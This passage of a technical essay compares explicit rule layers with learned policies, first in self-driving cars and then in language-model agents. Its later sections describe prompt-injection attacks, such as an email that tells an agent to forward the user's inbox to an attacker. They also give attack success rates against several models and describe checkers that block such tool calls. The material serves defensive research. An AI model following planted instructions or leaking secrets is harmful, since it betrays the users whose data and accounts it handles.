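| Remote staff | Assistants answer the car's questions | Operators watch and may intervene | Both can prevent or cause mistakes |
| Separate check on the path | Validation layer | None described | The difference a test would need to isolate |

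The paper describes the early performance of both services as strong, but that is a general assessment, not a crash rate. A crash rate requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven under the same conditions. When Tesla's robotaxis drove with an employee on board, their safety depended on both the software and the employee, so trips with and without an employee need separate rates. If employees prevented crashes, a combined rate would make the driverless cars look safer than they are.

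Tesla's emergency-braking figures for its supervised system have the same problem, because they measure the driver and the software together. The driver can take over before emergency braking becomes necessary, and can also choose to use the system only on easier roads.

The number of miles also limits what anyone can conclude. If one fleet has one injury crash per million miles, researchers would need about 47 million miles from each fleet to have an 80% chance of detecting that another has half that rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20% difference would take about 350 million miles from each. Even a crash-free record is weak evidence of safety when the fleet is small. A truck that crashed on average once every 150,000 miles would still have about a 1 in 19 chance of covering Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles without a crash.

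Deaths are even rarer. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally safe system would have about a 14% chance of covering 200 million miles without one. Waymo has therefore driven enough miles to provide good evidence about injuries, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Crashes also differ in severity, and companies may classify them differently, so a fair comparison would use the same definition for both fleets.

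### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A road test of whether learned policies drive better than explicit rules would keep the car, sensors, perception software and maps the same, and change only the component that decides how the car drives. Look did this in simulation. On public roads, a company could randomly assign one of two software versions to each trip, so that both drove the same streets at the same times of day and in the same weather. The remote assistants would follow the same procedures for both versions and not know which one was driving.

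It would be safer and cheaper to let the first version drive and record what the second would have done. NVIDIA's design has two stacks in one car, which makes that easier. But this would be an open-loop test, with the weakness that nuPlan exposed in 2023. If the second version would have crept forward at a junction, the recording could not show whether the oncoming driver would have yielded.

Both versions would also need similar development effort, and the test would have to include situations that neither team had prepared for. Agents trained on Bench2Drive's scenarios don't meet the second condition, nor does the expert whose rules were extended for Fail2Drive.

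The comparison also has to measure, besides crashes, the shares of trips that end in a blocked junction, a request for remote help or a broken traffic rule, because a car can avoid most crashes by staying still. One version would use explicit rules to choose between options such as "wait" and "enter" and leave steering and speed to a learned controller. The other would use the same controller without those rules. Most tests so far have compared a complete hand-written planner with a complete network, which is a much larger change than removing the rules.

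## Is explicit decision logic kept for assurance or for performance?

Switching off only the explicit rules in a car that already follows them would be a smaller change. The result would also help explain why companies keep those rules. Guan and colleagues find that many systems retain safety filters, even among those that researchers call end-to-end.

If developers keep explicit decision rules for assurance, removing them should weaken the evidence that the car is safe, but the car should still drive about as well on average. If they keep the rules for performance, removing them should make the car crash, break traffic laws or get stuck more often.

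Waymo's and Aurora's descriptions of their software don't include a test of driving with and without explicit decision logic. The closest results come from simulators, and they support both answers. TransFuser v6 does slightly better without the KAUST guard in familiar scenes but clearly worse in unfamiliar ones. FlowDrive also scores lower on nuPlan without its rule-based path selection, though nuPlan's scoring favours such rules.

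A road test could easily give the wrong answer, because a good check rarely acts. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and its rules prevent one more every 10 million miles. Switching the rules off would raise the rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per million miles. The company would need about 1.6 billion miles with the rules and as many without them to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In a shorter test, more people would be hurt without the rules, but average driving would look unchanged, as expected if the rules are kept for assurance.

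### How many miles without a death

Developers can try to do without explicit rules by counting outcomes, since a network that kills fewer people than human drivers do is safer however it makes its decisions. The difficulty is that deaths are rare. If a fleet's true death rate is F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−Fn). To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than F, the fleet has to drive until this chance falls to 5%:

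n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / F

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a fatality. The American rate for 2025 was lower, at 1.10 according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which raises the requirement to 272 million. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated 275 million from a rate of 1.09. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

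| Human drivers to match | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Arizona, 2025 | 1.50 | 200 million |
| California, 2025 | 1.11 | 270 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |

The 2026 figure comes from Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. It isn't directly comparable with a full year, because the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate (1.05) than the year as a whole. The state figures matter more, because a robotaxi company operating in Phoenix could choose the national rate or Arizona's, and the choice changes the requirement by 72 million miles. Both rates also include motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the requirement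 further.

If Waymo's 200 million driverless miles had involved no deaths, the company could claim with 89% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the national rate. Reaching 95% confidence would take 272 million miles with no deaths, 431 million with one, and 572 million with two. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with an average death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%.

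Injury rates are much easier to test than fatality rates. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock use for human drivers, a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

Changes to the software can raise the number of death-free miles needed. Suppose a company has driven 200 million miles without a death when it replaces its planning network. If all the old miles count towards the new version, it needs 72 million more. If half of them count, it needs 172 million, and if none do, 272 million. At four million miles a week, these distances would take 18, 43 and 68 weeks, and most developers would want to release another version before then. No formula gives the fraction that should count, so developers have to justify it from what changed, which is easier if they left part of the system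 alone.

An unchanged component can behave differently when its inputs change, as Waymo's priority-vehicle features did near school buses. The earlier test results did not hold for the new release, but a proof covering every combination of beliefs would have.

A post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises Kalra and Paddock's approach for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Its writer prefers to calculate how much the driving adds to developers' prior confidence. As a simplified example, suppose a car's death rate is either half the human rate (0.55 per 100 million miles) or double it (2.2), and its developers want to be 95% sure it is the lower rate. Each 100 million miles without a death multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by e^1.65, or about 5.2.

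| Confidence before launch | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 178 million |
| 80% | 94 million |
| 90% | 45 million |

Evidence gathered before launch can replace a great deal of driving. This evidence could come from an explicit decision layer, as well as from tests, simulations and the record of earlier versions.

### What explicit rules add to a safety case

Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue in *Building a credible case for safety* that developers making a safety case have to justify their criteria as well as their results. A safety case usually breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that developers can support separately.

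Take the claim that a car enters a junction on red less than once in every million red lights. For an end-to-end policy, the direct evidence is three million approaches to a red light without a violation, by the same formula as for deaths. These have to be closed-loop tests, because the car's own movements determine whether it stops in time. With an explicit rule, the developers can divide the claim into three:

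- When the software believes that the light is red, it does not choose to enter. A model checker can prove this.
- The software fails to detect a red light less than once in a million approaches.
- When the software chooses to stop, the brakes stop the car before the line.

Testing the second claim still takes three million approaches, but the rule makes that testing cheaper. The colour of a light does not depend on what the car does, so the developers can use recordings. They can also retrain the planner without repeating those tests, as long as they don't change the detector. If they train the detector and planner together, as in UniAD, they have to rerun the recordings after each release.

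Explicit logic also helps developers trace a requirement from the Highway Code to the code that implements it, but they can trace a requirement to a test just as well. Two published testing methods do this without requiring explicit rules inside the car. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo interprets the rules of the road and translates them into testable requirements, with minimum passing scores for groups of scenarios. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a similar approach, in which a car that breaks a prescriptive rule fails at once, and only cars that pass are assessed on how likely and how severe their failures are.

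A separate check adds more when it is independent of the network that proposes the path. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D. It lets developers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent components, so that one meets the full grade and the other needs only ordinary quality control. A developer could therefore meet grade D with a small checker rather than a huge network. This is a strong practical reason to keep explicit logic, but it depends on independence, which the KAUST guard lacked and Waymo has not fully explained. Waymo also separates the two roles during development, using a program called the Waymo Critic to look for bad driving in road and simulator data so that the driving software does not evaluate itself.

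After a crash, a symbolic agent's log shows which beliefs it held and which rule it applied. An end-to-end policy leaves no such record, but investigators can replay the sensor data with one thing changed. If they change a green light to red and the network still plans to enter the junction, it was probably not responding to the light. Replaying takes longer than reading a log and gives a less certain answer. Either kind of evidence is useful only if somebody independent can examine it, and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation in Brussels, points out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

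An explicit layer can also make a safety case less reliable. A proof is usually the most impressive evidence in the file, and it may make an assessor too confident about parts of the car it does not cover. In the example with two possible death rates, developers who should start with 50% confidence but start with 90% because of a proof would stop counting miles after 45 million, when they should be only 68% sure.

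This objection is about how people use the proof, and a well-organised safety case limits the damage by citing the proof only for the one claim it supports. Test results can mislead in the same way when the test miles are too few or too easy. The remaining objection is about effort, since a team could spend the months it takes to verify the decision rules on the detector instead.

### What the standards and laws require

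The four main standards differ mainly in the kind of hazard they cover.

| Standard | Subject | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Grade each hazard and meet requirements of matching strictness |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed pedestrian | Set criteria for acceptable risk and look for conditions that trigger failures |
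| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use AI | Set safety requirements for the component, control its data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 | Whole vehicles that can drive themselves | Present a safety case with goals, arguments and evidence |

*Risk Management Core* (2023) names ISO 21448 as one source of the requirement for risk acceptance criteria, which define how much risk is unreasonable. Waymo describes UL 4600 as technology-agnostic and says it explicitly does not prescribe a design process. None of the four requires a rule-based component, so a company could meet any of them with an end-to-end policy if it had enough evidence.

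The law follows the same pattern. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. UN Regulation 157 also contains explicit rules about behaviour, and its original version requires a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. A car whose network has learned to keep this distance complies as fully as one with the formula in its code.

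The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show by driving alone that it meets this limit, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. Manufacturers therefore need other evidence, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* notes that it remains unclear how they should address aspects of safety beyond accident statistics. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft global regulation for automated driving systems that also relies on safety cases and audits.

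The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, and a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government authorises it. The Act does not specify what form the car's software should take. In December 2025, China's industry ministry permitted two car models to drive themselves, each only on specified roads and below a set speed.

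In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars without advance approval, and NHTSA investigates problems afterwards, as it did with the school buses. The closest American equivalent to a compulsory check is a federal standard for automatic emergency braking on new cars, which NHTSA expects to prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once it is fully in force. According to Potter, the agency has postponed the deadline by two years. Even that standard tests only whether the car brakes, so manufacturers may use a trained network to decide when to brake.

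### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system although Tesla has described no rule-based check on the network's path. The approval might suggest that regulators do not require such a check.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists the evidence. RDW did more than 1,000 test runs itself, over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. It compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. It also made Tesla's mandatory reports monthly instead of yearly. The explanation doesn't discuss the software's architecture. RDW says it cannot always disclose what manufacturers tell it in confidence, so it may have considered explicit checks without saying so.

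The approval depends heavily on the driver, who does the job that a rule-based check would do in a driverless car. RDW stresses that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Sensors monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. When RDW announced the approval, it said this monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In a later explanation, it said "at least as safe".

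By the time of that explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the American death rate, even an average driver would have an 85% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the record is almost no evidence about deaths. RDW does not specify whether "relevant incidents" includes injuries. If it does, the record is much better evidence about injuries, because about 11 would be expected at the American rate. It would still describe the software and the driver together. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the system are not comparable, so Tesla cannot simply add its American miles to the Dutch total.

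ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that the system improves road safety, and that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance systems EU law already requires. ETSC also cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. ETSC campaigns against the approval, but its point about public evidence is easy to check because RDW published only a summary, not the data.

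The dispute has produced one explicit limit. Sweden indicated that it might oppose recognition of the approval because the system could be set to exceed the speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported on 3 November that RDW had approved changes Tesla had requested, including a lower cap on speeding. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the cap falls from 75 to 55 km/h. A car at 75 km/h has 86% more kinetic energy than one at 55 km/h.

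Assurance explains the speed cap fairly well. A regulator can write the cap down, test it and hold Tesla to it, which would be much harder with a general promise that the network has learned to choose sensible speeds. The cap also directly affects performance, because people are more likely to survive slower crashes. Tesla has not needed to reveal whether it enforces the cap with code or further training.

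Recognition across the EU requires a vote by member states. A committee discussed Tesla's system on 5 May without voting (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*, 2026). Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026), and ETSC's *Q&A* of 1 December 2026 gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. If member states agree, the European Commission must propose amendments to the UN regulation on driver assistance (ETSC, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*), so a single exemption could shape the rules for every manufacturer.

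The Dutch approval is good evidence that a European regulator will accept testing and data for a supervised system, with or without a rule layer. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator would do the same for a driverless car.

### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo does operate cars with nobody at the wheel, and it has published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a new version is ready. Several of them concern behaviour:

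- **Collision avoidance:** Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares the car's performance with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.
- **Predicted collision risk:** it estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity, from real events and from simulations of what would have happened otherwise, and compares them with human rates.
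- **Impeded progress:** it sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and cars that have to be recovered.
- **Rules of the road:** it compares the car's record on selected traffic rules with specified targets.

Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria as agnostic about architecture, and none of the behavioural criteria depends on whether a rule or a network made the decision. They do not publish the targets because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on the measures. An outsider therefore cannot calculate whether Waymo's cars would still pass without the validation layer.

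Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding its driverless service safely. Its stated reason is mainly assurance, since it is hard to understand how a single network makes its decisions. But the layer is also meant to block dangerous paths, which is a reason to expect fewer crashes. Under the published criteria, a validation layer would count mostly for performance, through better results in simulated conflicts and lower predicted crash rates. It could also count in the system safety review, where engineers look for hazards and show that they have reduced them.

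Waymo combines test scores, predicted rates and expert judgement because, as Favarò and colleagues write, a fully quantitative total of the risks from many different sources is "not currently achievable". Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. When safety is judged this way, a readable check may matter in ways that crash statistics don't capture, and it would then be valuable for assurance even if it rarely changed the car's path.

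Waymo probably already has the data to find out how often the layer prevents harm. It could simulate what would have happened if the car had followed each path the layer rejected, using the kind of simulation it already uses to predict collisions. If the layer rejected one path every 100,000 miles, 200 million miles would contain 2,000 rejections. If 300 of those paths ended in simulated crashes, the layer is preventing harm on the road. If almost none did, its main value is in the safety case, and its unnecessary interventions are a drawback. The answer would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react, but Waymo would not need to drive another billion miles to get it.

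## Does the argument carry over to language-model agents?

Researchers have tested language-model agents with and without explicit rules, a comparison missing for Waymo and Aurora. These agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that read email, cancel a booking or transfer money. The model proposes a call, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result before the model proposes the next one.

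Developers usually write an agent's rules into its instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the text guides the model but doesn't guarantee compliance, and recommends a hard mechanism wherever the policy can be defined precisely. The mechanism is normally a program that checks each tool call before it takes effect, much as a shield checks a driving command. It has to handle both the model's own mistakes and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

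### A permission policy and a blocked call

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker that tests an agent's tool calls against a list of permission rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the call's details, such as the recipient. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows. Nobody could write these rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

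In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in a particular email.

| Step | Call the agent proposes | Checker | Effect on the permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for that email | Allows it | The email asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account. The drafting model proposes three more permissions, which need approval. |
| 2 | Look up the user's Slack name | Allows it | The Slack permission narrows to that one recipient. |
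| 3 | Read the 20 latest emails | Allows it | One email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to Eve, an attacker. A permission to send email would need approval, and the approver refuses. |
| 4 | Email the inbox to Eve | Blocks it | None |
| 5 | Send the summary to the user on Slack | Allows it | None |

After the block, the agent receives an error message with the reason and finishes the original task.

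If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A constraint solver checks whether each new permission has been approved, so the agent gains none without approval, even if an email completely misleads the drafting model.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but in these main tests Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well a language model drafts permissions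 and provides little evidence about the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

### Rules with a trigger, a check and a remedy

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that can do more than block actions. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, for example, a rule triggered by transfers can check whether Bob is a verified family member and, if he isn't, ask the user. Other remedies stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider. Gwendolen plans have a similar form, but they produce the agent's choices, while these rules only intervene in choices a model has already made.

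Wang and colleagues also tested a language model that directs a robot arm. One rule stops the arm from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a robot task took about 10 seconds on average and a coding task about 25.

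Their driving test used six rules in eight scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's driving software, had broken a traffic law or got stuck. With the rules, the car complied in every run. This supports checking a learned driver less than it seems to, because the rules changed the settings of Apollo's motion planner and did not veto a network's path. One rule takes effect when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, and sets the following, yielding and overtaking distances to 10, 15 and 20 metres. By comparison, the RSS formula required 40.4 metres in the earlier example of two cars travelling at 20 metres a second.

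When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they worked in five of the eight scenarios. Its rules for traffic lights failed to specify the right behaviour, and its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

### Tracking where data came from

Checking that an agent has permission to send email does not show whether an attacker chose the address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by separating planning from reading. One language model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. When the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. An attacker who controls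 the email can change a value but cannot add a step to the program.

Suppose the program reads a message channel, has the second model find Bob's address there, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. The policy might be:

□(send_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

Anyone who can post in the channel could have planted a false address, so the interpreter labels the address untrusted and the policy blocks the message, even when the address is correct.

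Nikolaou and colleagues add model checking before the program runs. Their software turns the program into a finite set of states and checks it against the policy. If the check fails, the planning model receives the sequence of steps that broke the rule and rewrites the program. This is close to what Dennis and Fisher do with a BDI agent, except that a language model writes a new program for every request. The method works because the program is short and its calls have names. The check assumes that any loop may repeat or end at any point, so it can reject some safe programs.

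### What the rules achieve and what they cost

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) compares several systems on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. In the paper's own design, the agent works with short summaries and reference numbers in place of protected data. A separate program carries out an external action only if it matches the exact request that the policy approved, so it blocks the action if the agent changes the recipient after approval.

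| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 | 68 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

Every defence lowered the number of completed tasks, and the one that stopped every attack lowered it most. Ma and Schmid had an interest in the result, and they adapted the rival systems to their test. CaMeL completed 49 of the same 97 tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, so how much it lowers task completion depends heavily on the model and the set-up. SecureClaw also benefited from software that replaced reference numbers with the exact text the benchmark expected. In a separate set of runs, removing this software step reduced the ordinary tasks it completed from 55 to 45.

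Rules can also prevent forbidden actions with little effect on task success. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines and shops, the booking tool accepts any well-formed request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that an agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable reservation without triggering an error. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, while guarded agents made none. Task success did not change significantly when the agent received an explanation of each refusal.

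The zero is partly true by construction, since the same policy both blocked the calls and counted them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on the same benchmark and found no significant effect. The evidence that rules improve performance in customer service is therefore weak. Their clearer benefit is assurance, because they block forbidden calls whichever model makes them.

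*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent writes small programs and a compiler rejects any that could leak protected data. Compared with the same models without these constraints, success on τ²-bench rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points across three models. The team attributes the gain to clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages, which would help even if there were nothing to protect. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, success fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%.

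*NOMOS* (2026) reports that a language-model checker added 74% to the average running time, while a fixed-rule check took microseconds.

### What carries over from driving

The division between a learned proposer and an explicit checker carries over to language-model agents almost unchanged, as does Sha's requirement that the checker not depend on the component it checks. *NOMOS* meets this requirement by using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, not the model's own claims.

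Hand-written rules have the same problem with open-ended behaviour. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for 25 kinds of risky code, and expect new risks to need new rules. When o1 was asked for a rule to prevent dangerous pouring, it banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle filled with wine. Like the programmer's rules for passing a double-parked van, these rules fail because a short condition replaces a judgement about the whole situation.

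*Sapien* (2026) handles such judgements by letting a rule call a language model to answer a question, such as whether a message is on a certain subject. The rule can then cover more cases, but its answer is only as reliable as the model's. Waymo's validation layer involves the same compromise.

The checker is also limited by what it can observe. A rule about family members fails if the list of relatives is wrong, just as the driving agent enters the junction if perception misses a pedestrian. Ma and Schmid measured this kind of failure by keeping the rules correct but making their software overlook protected fields at random. Protected values leaked in 44 of 496 attacked scenarios when the software overlooked about 5% of the fields, and in 85 when it overlooked 20%.

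### Where software differs from traffic

The case for a separate symbolic decision layer is much easier to defend for tool calls than for steering. A call to send a file to someone already has a name, a recipient and a definite time, so engineers do not have to extract a discrete choice from continuous motion.

This advantage depends on the tools, though. An agent with a Python interpreter has a single named tool that accepts any program. Wang and colleagues' rule for one such case searches the program for requests to unapproved websites and for commands that output the result, and they acknowledge that tracing the data through the program would be more accurate. An agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen is a harder case. Its output is a position in an image, so it has more in common with a camera-to-steering network than with an agent that calls a booking tool, and Shi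 and colleagues say that their permissions do not cover this case.

Sequences of calls also matter, because an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to post messages, but not to post the file's contents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that typical rules in use inspect only the pending call and perhaps one fact recorded earlier. *Sapien* instead checks each call against everything the agent has done so far.

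One RSS formula can cover cars at any speed because stopping distance follows a physical law. Software has no equivalent law, since no single quantity links deleting a file, refunding a ticket and emailing a customer. The closest equivalent is the rule behind CaMeL, that untrusted text must not determine where private data goes. This rule covers attacks that nobody has listed, but it does not stop an agent from refunding the wrong customer when no attacker is involved.

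Harm can also depend on meaning. A message to an approved colleague may contain a false accusation even if every field a rule can test looks normal. Ma and Schmid say an action their policy allows may still be the wrong one for the user. Progent does not cover an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer one product among several acceptable ones, since the agent is permitted to buy any of them. By contrast, the worst outcomes in traffic are collisions, which a program can at least define by position.

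Rare failures become more likely when an adversary writes some of the inputs. Other drivers seldom try to make an automated car crash, so a fault that appears once in ten million miles stays rare, but an attacker looks for such a fault and triggers it repeatedly. If a planted instruction works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The earlier calculations of how many miles a fleet must drive assume that future conditions resemble past ones, but an adversary has a strong incentive to make them differ.

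Refusing is usually a better fallback in software than in driving, because a blocked email leaves the world as it was, whereas a car that brakes in a fast lane creates a new hazard. A software system can also offer an alternative when it refuses. Ma and Schmid's system may propose saving a draft and asking for approval, which is more helpful than a guard that can only stop the car. Excess caution therefore does little harm in some cases. When Ma and Schmid marked up to 20% of harmless fields as protected, the share of completed tasks hardly changed.

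However, a shield can disrupt an agent's work. In the simulated missions of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode with an attack. The planner could often find another way, but most of the disruption affected tasks that would not have broken a rule.

A car at a junction can obey every prohibition by waiting, but an agent that has a duty to act can violate it, and cause harm, by doing nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that should disconnect an infected computer from the network. An attacker can succeed by persuading the agent to do nothing, and a checker that only blocks calls would never intervene. In their model checker, the duty can be written as the property ◊isolate_host, which means that the agent eventually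 isolates the machine. In a test with seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different property, the model checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team chose the properties to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what kind of rule a veto misses, not how often such cases arise.

### A language model as a component

If tool calls are already discrete, a symbolic program could make the decisions and use a language model only to read text. An airline might write a BDI agent with plans for cancelling, rebooking and refunding. The model would turn a customer's message into beliefs, such as "the customer wants a refund", and the agent would choose what to do. Developers could verify the agent once with AJPF and then replace the language model without repeating the proof.

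The argument for a separate symbolic decision layer is strongest where a written policy already lists the permitted actions, as it does for airline bookings. It is stronger there than in driving because a refund doesn't need a learned controller to carry it out at the right speed and angle. The layer may still act on a false belief if the model misreads the customer's message, but the agent can ask the customer to confirm before acting, which a driver cannot do with a pedestrian.

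The design fails on tasks that nobody has planned for, which are the ones where users most want agents. In the Progent example, the agent learns only from the email that it needs Slack. A programmer would have had to foresee that an email might call for Slack, and even CaMeL's planning model would struggle, because it writes its program before the email has been read. CaMeL is a compromise, since a conventional interpreter controls execution and calls the reading model as a function, but a language model still writes the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds an agent on similar principles, reports that some classes of task required its designers to relax the defences.

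### Whether better-trained models are enough

Developers could instead improve the model until it follows the policy without a checker, and some evidence suggests this could work. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo without any defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o, 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injected instructions. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed no secrets in 120 trials with planted instructions, even with the compiler's protection switched off. If models keep improving, a rule layer will block fewer real violations but will still make unnecessary refusals.

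A model's resistance to attacks on one benchmark is a poor guide to its resistance on another. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood most AgentDojo attacks, but when Ma and Schmid ran it without protection on ASB, 49.8% of attacks succeeded. Against the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, 64.6% succeeded. With SecureClaw, no attack succeeded against either model in 2,000 attempts. The two benchmarks use different attacks and software, so the figures do not show that the model got worse, but they do show that a developer cannot rely on the better result. Stronger models may do better than these.

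A clean record also doesn't rule out leaks. By the formula used earlier for miles without a death, 120 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 2.5% at 95% confidence. Sonnet 4.6 did leak secrets in two of 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or pretended to have authority. MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in eight of 11 such trials. With the compiler's check, neither model leaked anything.

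*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic rule is not necessarily a correct one, and *NOMOS* adds that a checker without judgement will carry out a faulty policy exactly as written. A good model might notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case and ask someone, which is a reason to combine a well-trained model with a small set of rules rather than choose between them. When Shi and colleagues added their permissions to the two models that had best resisted attacks, the rate of successful attacks fell further, from 6.8% to 0.5% for one and from 4.8% to 0.3% for the other.
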